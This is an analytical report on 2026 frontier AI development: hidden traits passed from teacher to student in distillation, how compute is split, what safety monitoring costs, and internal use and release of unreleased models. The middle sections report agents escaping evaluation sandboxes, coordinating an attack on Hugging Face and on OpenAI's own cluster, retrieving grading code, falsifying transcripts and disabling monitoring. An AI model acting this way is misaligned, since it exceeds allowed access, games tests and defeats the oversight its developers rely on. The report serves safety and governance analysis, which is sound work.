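The company should set aside its tests before the teacher writes any training text, and keep them out of both the teacher's and the student's training. *Data Laundering* (2024) showed that a teacher trained on test questions can raise its student's scores through other data that looks legitimate. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding benchmark questions directly to the training data raised scores by an average of 10.8 points. The test answers should come from a source other than the teacher, and the tests should include rare facts and problems with an unfamiliar structure.

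Next, the company should train a control student with the same starting parameters, prompts and number of steps, but without the teacher under test. Its training answers can come from people or from an older model that the company trusts. König and colleagues used the unmodified teacher and calculated how much of the damage the student took on:

share = (student − control student) / (flawed teacher − normal teacher)

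The most heavily altered Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. That 54-point gap is 61% of the teacher's 88-point increase. A company looking for an unknown flaw has no normal teacher to compare with, so it can't calculate this share, but it can still learn from the gap between the two students. It would need about 700 prompts for each student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 10%.

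Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that the company could check for hidden traits cheaply by training a small LoRA add-on on the teacher's text before paying for the full run. Such add-ons absorbed hidden traits much more strongly than full training did. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines the text itself. It approximately recovered the teacher's hidden prompt even from data that barely changed the students. A flaw that came from the teacher's training instead of a prompt may be harder to recover.

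The third step is to test the finished student's safety without relying on the teacher's results. The tests should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, questions the student can't know the answer to, and agent tasks where cheating is possible. Testers should repeat them with several system prompts, because a trait may appear under only one. They should also read the student's ordinary answers. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal in everyday replies.

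Behavioural tests will miss some things. Nobody would have found the switch to French without a female name in the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher model biased against owls never named owls as their favourite, but their internal representations of images had shifted towards owls. Comparing the student's activations with the control student's could reveal a change like this, though somebody would have to work out what it means.

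Finally, the company should record the exact version of each teacher and its base model, the prompts and filters, the models that graded or selected data, and any training or testing code that a model wrote. Cloud and colleagues warned that a model misaligned at any point in development could pass the misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates. If the company discovers a flaw a year later, it can use these records to find which of its models could have inherited the flaw and which teacher is clean enough to use in repairing them.

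## Dividing computing power among competing uses

A company needs chips to train a student model and a control student, and to do a test run with a second teacher model. It could use the same chips for final training runs, experiments, agents that work for its own staff, or the safety teams' testing and monitoring of models. It could also use them to serve customers, who are the only users that pay.

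### Public estimates of the split

No developer publishes a full breakdown of its compute spending. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's for 2024 at about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training compute and roughly $2 billion for research compute. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reported figures presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

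Final training runs took a small part of the $5 billion. The run for GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the period, used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle values of those ranges put the cost at about $400 million, and the highest values put it at $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI didn't release.

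Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with far smaller budgets than OpenAI's. It attributes OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments to the many plausible research directions that a company at the frontier has to test. Epoch AI expects experiments to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so their share would be somewhat lower if measured in arithmetic operations instead of spending.

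In 2025 OpenAI's research and development compute grew to a projected $9 billion, by Epoch AI's count, and inference took about 40% of the company's compute, Epoch AI estimates, up from roughly 26% the year before. At Anthropic, the customers' share has since moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out these figures from the company's stock-market prospectus:

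| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free users, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold and its revenue 14-fold, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. The company could have sold more, since it reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* suggests why Anthropic left that demand unmet: the prospectus treats recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

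The prospectus doesn't break down the 66%, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to agents. The totals are also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

None of these estimates has a separate entry for distillation, which is probably a small item. The earlier break-even example needed 2.6 × 10^23 operations to label the text and train the student. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $360,000. Using a teacher ten times as large to label ten times as much text would cost about $28 million, or 0.3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months. Having the teacher write long solutions costs more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading developer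 will use 20% of its compute in 2027 to generate synthetic training data, 35% for experiments and 5–10% to run AI researchers. No developer has published figures to test this forecast against.

### How quickly internal agents grew

OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices it charges customers. The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, and the later ones appear in TechRadar.

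| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median rose about fourfold in two months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, had already found that rate in early October. iXBT reports that running time also grew, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Other departments took up agents too, but more slowly. OpenAI (2026) found that median use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 in research, 32 times higher in customer support and 13 times higher in legal.

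### What an agent's tokens cost

List prices greatly overstate what the chips cost. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's ratio is similar, $2,400 of use costs it about $350. The true cost may be lower still, because many customers pay less than the list price. For example, TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber on the $200 plan can get up to $14,000 worth of use.

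The larger cost can be the revenue the company gives up, which depends on who would otherwise have used the chips:

| Alternative use of the same chips | Revenue given up on $2,400 of agent use |
|---|---|
| None, because demand is low at that hour | $0 |
| Subscribers on the $200 plan who use all they can | about $34 |
| Customers who pay the list price for every token | $2,400 |

The company can't subtract serving costs from the last figure, because it has to pay for the chips either way. It would avoid some partner fees and marketing, which took about 19 cents of each dollar at Anthropic, so the loss would be closer to $1,900. Selling many more tokens might also require a price cut. A company should run long, non-urgent agent jobs while its customers are asleep.

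Estimating the total requires the average, which a few very heavy users pull far above the median. If spending follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for such skewed data, the October figures imply an average of about $11,000 per researcher per day. If OpenAI had 2,000 research staff, an illustrative number, their agents would use $22 million a day at list prices, or about $3.3 million a day in chip costs. OpenAI's $50 billion for the year is $137 million a day, so the chip costs for agents would be a little over 2% of it.

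That is a small share, but if use kept doubling every month while the supply of chips tripled every year, agents would need nearly all of OpenAI's compute within about six months. Growth has to slow soon unless tokens come to take much less compute to produce.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. It reports median answers, to two separate questions, of 30% of team compute and 40% of team headcount. Each answer implies a researcher uplift, U, because people who would barely accept a trade presumably expect to get as much done either way.

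For headcount, a team that keeps its agents and 60% of its people matches the full team without agents when:

0.6 × U = 1, so U = 1.67

The compute answer also needs Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A team with agents and 70% of its compute matches a team with no agents and all of its compute when:

U^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, so U = 0.7^(−0.45/0.55) = 1.34

The staff's two answers could be consistent, since both give an uplift of 1.67 if the labour exponent is 0.41, which is inside the range Greenblatt finds plausible. Across that range, the uplift implied by the compute answer varies from 1.17 at an exponent of 0.7 to 2.3 at an exponent of 0.3.

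Even with the right exponents, these would be weak estimates. The staff surveyed didn't actually have to give up any chips or colleagues. The three-month period probably inflates their answers, because a team that has reorganised its work around agents would lose more in its first months without them than it would later. Headcount is also a poor measure of labour, because a manager forced to cut 40% of a team would keep the strongest people, and a smaller team spends less time coordinating. If the remaining 60% could do 70% of the work, the implied uplift would fall from 1.67 to 1.43. On the other hand, some staff may have given a low number because they didn't want to trade away colleagues at all.

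The question is still a useful check on the much higher numbers people give when asked how productive they feel. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March. If that figure is literally true, a team with that uplift should be willing to lose three-quarters of its people to keep its agents. At the autumn average of 12, it should be willing to lose 92% of them. The two companies' staff used different models, but few research teams seem likely to accept either trade.

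### How many chips agents should get

The survey asked about losing agents completely. To divide its chips, a company needs to know what somewhat more or less agent compute would change. Suppose that every doubling of agent compute multiplies researchers' output by 2^e, and that agents and experiments share a fixed supply. Under Greenblatt's rule, research goes fastest when the agents' share of that supply is:

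share = 0.55e / (0.55e + 0.45)

| Gain in researchers' output from doubling agent compute | e | Best share for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 24% |

AI 2027 forecasts that agents will get between an eighth and two-ninths of the compute they share with experiments. That division would be best if doubling agent compute raised output by between 8% and 18%. Nobody has published a measurement of this gain. A company could measure it by repeating the earlier trial, but increasing agent budgets instead of experiment compute.

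If each doubling of use adds 10% to output, as assumed above, a researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile, who uses almost ten times as much as the median researcher, gets about 36% more done. The extra use costs roughly $3,000 a day in chips. That could be worth the money for an exceptional researcher, but a company probably shouldn't give everyone the same budget.

More agent work can also lengthen the queue for experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company links this to greater use of its coding agent, though its supply of compute had also grown a lot.

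### The cost of monitoring

Safety work competes for the same computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. When one finds a possible problem, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the whole sequence of activity. The compute needed for monitoring therefore depends partly on how often the detectors raise an alarm, and an agent testing network security presumably triggers them more often than one tidying a chart.

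The 20% applies only to work that OpenAI monitors this way. In August, that meant RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. An OpenAI spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored work took a quarter of a company's chips, monitoring would take another 5% of them.

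When the supply of chips is fixed, chips for monitoring have to come from other uses. If agents run on 120 chips, moving 20 of them to monitoring means the agents do a sixth less work. If doubling the agents' compute adds 10% to researchers' output, losing a sixth of it reduces that output by about 2.5% and slows research on methods by about 1.4%. Even if doubling adds 20%, research on methods slows by less than 3%. By this estimate, monitoring agents takes away little compared with what they add. In RL, however, the model's attempts are the training itself, so a sixth fewer attempts means a sixth less training.

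Chips may not be the main expense. OpenAI reports that moving its research into more secure environments took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay, though it gives no figures. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August while the company ran smaller tests. Staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers moving from other work. OpenAI hasn't published what share of its compute goes to safety research and testing.

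### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted one class of model, Astra, requiring researchers to run it in higher-security environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class RL work fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

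These percentages are enough to work out how large Astra's share had been. If a is Astra's share before the restriction, then:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a, so a ≈ 0.25

Setting the total before the restriction at 100 gives:

| RL compute analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI calls the pattern consistent with substitution, and its researchers described finding other uses for the chips they could no longer use for Astra. They had good reason to do so, because a developer usually pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Several of Anthropic's contracts, for example, require minimum payments.

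Data from one week at one company can't prove that the restriction caused all of the shift. Work on other models may have been rising anyway as teams recovered from the July shutdown. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the chips used for Astra-class runs were running tests of the new safety and security measures, so part of the later decline could be due to those tests ending. The data cover only some RL workloads and leave out pre-training, internal agents and customers.

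Chips moved to another model may produce less progress. An idea that only helps at Astra's scale may be hard to test well on a smaller model, in which case the restriction slowed OpenAI by more than 2%. But many improvements to training code, data and RL methods probably carry over between models, and researchers could keep working on those.

Anyone who wants to slow one line of work therefore has to decide whether the aim is to slow only that work or the whole company. Restricting Astra greatly reduced RL work on a model that OpenAI wasn't yet sure it could contain, which was the purpose. It would have done very little to slow the whole company. Doing that would require a limit on total research compute or a rule about where the freed chips may go.

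OpenAI chose to move Astra's safety and alignment workloads to the secure environments first, so those workloads could resume before the rest. A company could go further and reserve the freed chips for safety research. It could also sell the chips' computing time to customers, which would be easy for a developer with more demand than it can serve. Selling it would slow research for a while, though the extra revenue could later pay for more chips.

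## Running unreleased models inside the company

OpenAI restricted Astra before any customer could use it, because a working model can do harm even before release. Release makes a model available to millions of people, some of them malicious. Internal use involves far fewer people, but it can give the model access to the company's code, chips and other models.

An agent that debugs training jobs has to read internal code, start jobs on a cluster and change shared settings. A customer's agent normally has no such access to the developer's systems. An internal agent that misbehaves could ruin research, copy a model's parameters or weaken the safety tests for the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly treats internal use as a likelier source of catastrophe from misalignment than external use. (Misalignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended.)

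Rare behaviour occurs more often when a company runs more agents. If one agent in 10,000 tries something seriously unauthorised, a researcher who starts 16 agents a day would see this about once every 20 months, while a company that starts 20,000 a day would see it twice a day.

Developers also leave many of the safeguards they build for customers out of internal tests, sometimes deliberately. To measure how well a model can hack, a company has to switch off the filters that normally make it refuse. When OpenAI later repeated one such test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

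Outsiders seldom see what happens when companies run unreleased models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only in a one-month pilot. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. The other developers may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

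### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one research model, which was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and which the company never planned to release.

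According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They took control of some of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20.

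From July 13, agents also attacked OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI later said that on July 19 five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A security alert that day led to the investigation that uncovered the rest of the activity.

#### Why the agents did it

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Early accounts had suggested that they were looking for the answers to their test. Many already had an answer they had got by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so their attack on another company did not raise their scores.

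The tasks were part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded attempts to probe the test environment, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. A company that looked for such a trend during training could catch the problem before giving the model to anyone.

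The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to blame the attack on confusion. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside its task and paused, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to stop just because it recognises that an action is wrong.

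METR's evidence on motive is good but incomplete. Two METR staff and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review. The transcripts were so long that the three reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The attack on OpenAI's own cluster was outside the reviewers' remit, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

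#### What OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they had found and restarted the evaluations, and by July 8 the agents were communicating again.

OpenAI used monitors to read models' reasoning in most internal coding agents and many large training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

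Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude was told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. This is a better excuse for the model than anything in OpenAI's account, though Anthropic later walked back its claim, in a letter to Congress, that the misconfiguration was to blame rather than misaligned goals.

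One incident stayed hidden for a worryingly long time. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

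### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation and locked away the parameters of the model responsible. For two weeks, it paused RL training on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. Other research continued, and after the August restrictions on Astra, most of the freed chips went to other models.

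OpenAI's new security rules separate risky workloads from one another and from the internet, so that one breach shouldn't give access to everything else. The company also removed shared services that agents might exploit, and it continuously tests the barriers with its own models. Its monitoring now covers evaluations like the one that went wrong.

If OpenAI staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors first detecting a problem, so an agent could have up to an hour before staff stop it. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. If that attack took six hours, a group of agents working at the same rate would take about 2,800 actions in an hour. OpenAI's eventual goal of automatic shutdown for severe cases therefore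 makes sense.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. Graders now reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and new exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address the causes more directly than stronger barriers do, but OpenAI hasn't published results showing how well they work. In early October, the company reported that internally deployed agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

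California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. He claims the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those business practices. Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

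The signs from late May are the best evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. In its defence, the company had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. This is a weaker defence for the missing monitors, because OpenAI already had monitors and chose where to run them.

### How safe Anthropic's internal models are

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The report covered models as of July 15, including one that the company used only internally. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that rating. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards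 and alignment training.

Anthropic argues that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about. It claims only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is hidden and affects everything a model does, and it also relies on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. METR found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Without the claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely, the main reassurance left is that the models' abilities are limited, and that reassurance weakens with each new model.

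METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

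Even a correct rating would soon be out of date. The three unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent productivity gains finished training between July and October, so the rating may not cover the models its staff now use most. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities requires testing each new model before researchers start using it.

### Whether safety research can keep pace

Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every six months and spends two months checking it. If its research goes twice as fast, the models arrive every three months and the same checks take up two-thirds of that time. The company will be tempted to shorten the checks. It has more reason for caution at that point, because METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

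One answer is to put more people on the checks. OpenAI reports that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. In the example, 77% more staff could finish two months of checks in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly, which would almost keep up with a doubling in pace. But some problems take time to appear, however many people look for them. At OpenAI, nearly two months passed between the agents' first unauthorised message and the attack.

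The 77% figure also measures human effort, so it can't show whether the work made any model safer. Growth sped up after the July incident, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting level. Meanwhile, its agents went from running for less than one workday per human workday before June to 3.1 workdays in mid-August. Unless the research staff shrank, human safety work per hour of agent activity fell by more than 40%.

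The other answer is that the same agents can do safety research. OpenAI argues more generally that an automated AI researcher can also study alignment, and that capable models can help defend against dangerous ones. Some safety work already requires AI models. For example, a person reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts at one minute each would need about 4,000 working years.

The results so far are mixed. Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers on one open safety problem, but their method didn't carry over cleanly to production models. The AI search for security incidents missed one. METR needed AI agents to investigate OpenAI's transcripts but couldn't fully trust the agents.

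The dispute depends largely on how easily people can check the agents' safety research. A new training method that works will raise a benchmark score, but a new safety method may score the same whether it has made a model safer or only taught it how to pass the test. If safety work is harder to check, faster agents will speed up capability research more than safety research. The agent doing the safety research may also have the flaw it is supposed to find.

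OpenAI concedes that safety may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On present evidence, a company can count on agents to search logs and run tests, but it shouldn't plan its schedule assuming they will solve alignment in time.

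### What law and company policy require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

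Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack didn't count because nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is arguably narrower, because it applies to models that deceive their developer in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was about hacking. Reports to the state don't have to become public.

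The EU's AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout development, but they need a full assessment only before releasing a model. A developer that uses its best model only internally therefore has fewer duties in Europe than one that sells it.

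Company policies fill some of the gap:

| Company | What its policy provides for internal models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A pause in development when a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk |
| Anthropic | A review before internal use, risk reports every three to six months, and senior sign-off on large advances |
| Google DeepMind | Since a 2025 revision, safety reviews that extend to large internal deployments of models able to automate much AI research |

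When Astra tested OpenAI's commitment in practice, the company paused only the runs that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It is now rewriting the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls Anthropic's policy a plan because the company can change it at any time.

These policies matter more because SB 53 holds companies to what they have written, and a vague framework leaves it unclear what they must do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this as necessary flexibility. Companies do need to revise safeguards quickly as models change, but a rule can leave the methods open and still require someone to review each new model before staff get it.

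### Before researchers get a new model

The incidents of 2026 suggest a minimum that a developer should have ready:

| What to have in place | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A safety review by people who can refuse access | Give them the finished model and let them extend the deadline |
| No more access than the first tasks need | List every system, credential and shared service the agents can reach |
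| Barriers between agents on separate tasks | Have a security team and an older model look for gaps |
| Monitoring of every run with tools, including evaluations | Plant realistic violations and count the alarms |
| Records that agents can't alter | Compare them with a copy kept elsewhere |
| A person on duty who can stop a run, and an automatic stop for the worst alerts | Hold an unannounced drill at night |
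| An acceptable way for an agent to give up | Include impossible tasks and see what the agents do |
| An outside assessor | Agree in advance on access and on what the assessor may publish |

The records need special care because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitoring also needs several stages because serious incidents are rare. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, but these contained only four incidents. No human team could have reviewed that many transcripts alone.

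How useful outside assessors' findings are depends on the terms they work under. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Developers should also agree in advance on how outsiders will investigate an incident. The Decoder reports that METR warned a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

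The company should then give the model to a small group first. A fixed delay helps, such as the 14 days Anthropic is trying before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Even after 3,000 trial runs without a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At 20,000 runs a day, that would mean up to 20 violations a day, and it would take 60,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one a day. These figures also assume that each agent acts independently, which the agents at OpenAI did not. The trial should therefore include large groups of agents running at once, and the company should widen access in steps, with full monitoring at each one.

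## Deciding when to release a model and when to keep it inside

Once staff have used a new model for a while without serious trouble, the company has to decide whether to give anyone outside access. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back finished models for safety reasons in 2026, and some of their employees now think the strongest models should never be released.

### Five options

A company can move from one of these options to another as it learns more about the model.

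| Option | Revenue and serving cost | Research speed | Safety and security | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Earliest sales, heavy demand for chips | Customers compete with the company's own agents | Flaws reach everyone, and rivals can train on the answers | Anyone can test the model |
| Release to selected users | Some sales, low total serving cost | Hardly affected | The company can vet and watch a small group | Depends on what the users may publish |
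| Release only a distilled student | Each token costs little to serve | The large model stays free for research | Less skill to misuse, but possibly inherited flaws | People may take the student for the company's best |
| Use internally first | Sales come later | Staff benefit before rivals do | More time for tests, though internal agents can still do harm | Little before release |
| Never release | No direct sales | The model works only on research | No misuse by customers, but thieves still want the weights | Whatever the company discloses |

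Releasing the largest model isn't always the most profitable choice. Suppose a rack of chips can generate 100 million tokens an hour from a small model, or 10 million from a model ten times the size. At $2 per million tokens, the small model earns $200 an hour. The large one has to sell for $20 per million to match that. If customers will pay only $15, the company earns $50 an hour less on every rack it switches to the large model. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it gives up less revenue by keeping a large model inside than the model's list price suggests.

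Releasing a student avoids much of this problem, but it makes the company's real position harder to judge. A customer who tests the student learns little about what the teacher can do, and a government that judges progress by public models will have an outdated view.

Releasing a model only to selected users is most useful when its skills help attackers and defenders alike. Security teams can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally capable model. However, the company has to choose the users, and everyone else's software stays exposed for longer.

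### Models that companies have held back

The evidence for these cases varies a lot. The account of Claude 3.5 Opus comes mostly from a December 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the firm, Anthropic had finished training the model and it performed well, but Anthropic kept it inside and used it to write training data and score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was cheaper to serve. Anthropic had promised to release Opus that year but didn't.

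In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger or more expensive model had helped train 3.5 Sonnet. He said the training took place nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the first version of Sonnet, from June 2024, better than the October upgrade. His denial therefore leaves open whether Opus helped with the upgrade. The report is plausible, but it shouldn't count as a documented case of distillation.

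Llama 4 Behemoth is a firmer example because Meta said it used the model to teach Maverick. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 but released only the smaller Llama 4 models. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If so, Meta kept the model inside because it was disappointing, and safety had little to do with the decision.

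Safety concerns briefly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic released the model after almost a week of tests showed that it was less capable than the staff had feared.

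A year later, Anthropic delayed a release by four months. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The restricted access was public knowledge at the time, but the February date and the size of the lead come from Amodei's account.

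The revenue at stake was probably large. Anthropic's serving costs imply sales of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. If general access to Mythos would have raised sales by a fifth (an invented figure), each month of delay cost roughly $540 million, and four months cost more than $2 billion. In return, the partners got a head start on defense. It lasted at most about eight months, because by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic.

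OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. When a successor is that close, holding a model back for a few weeks can use up much of its commercial life.

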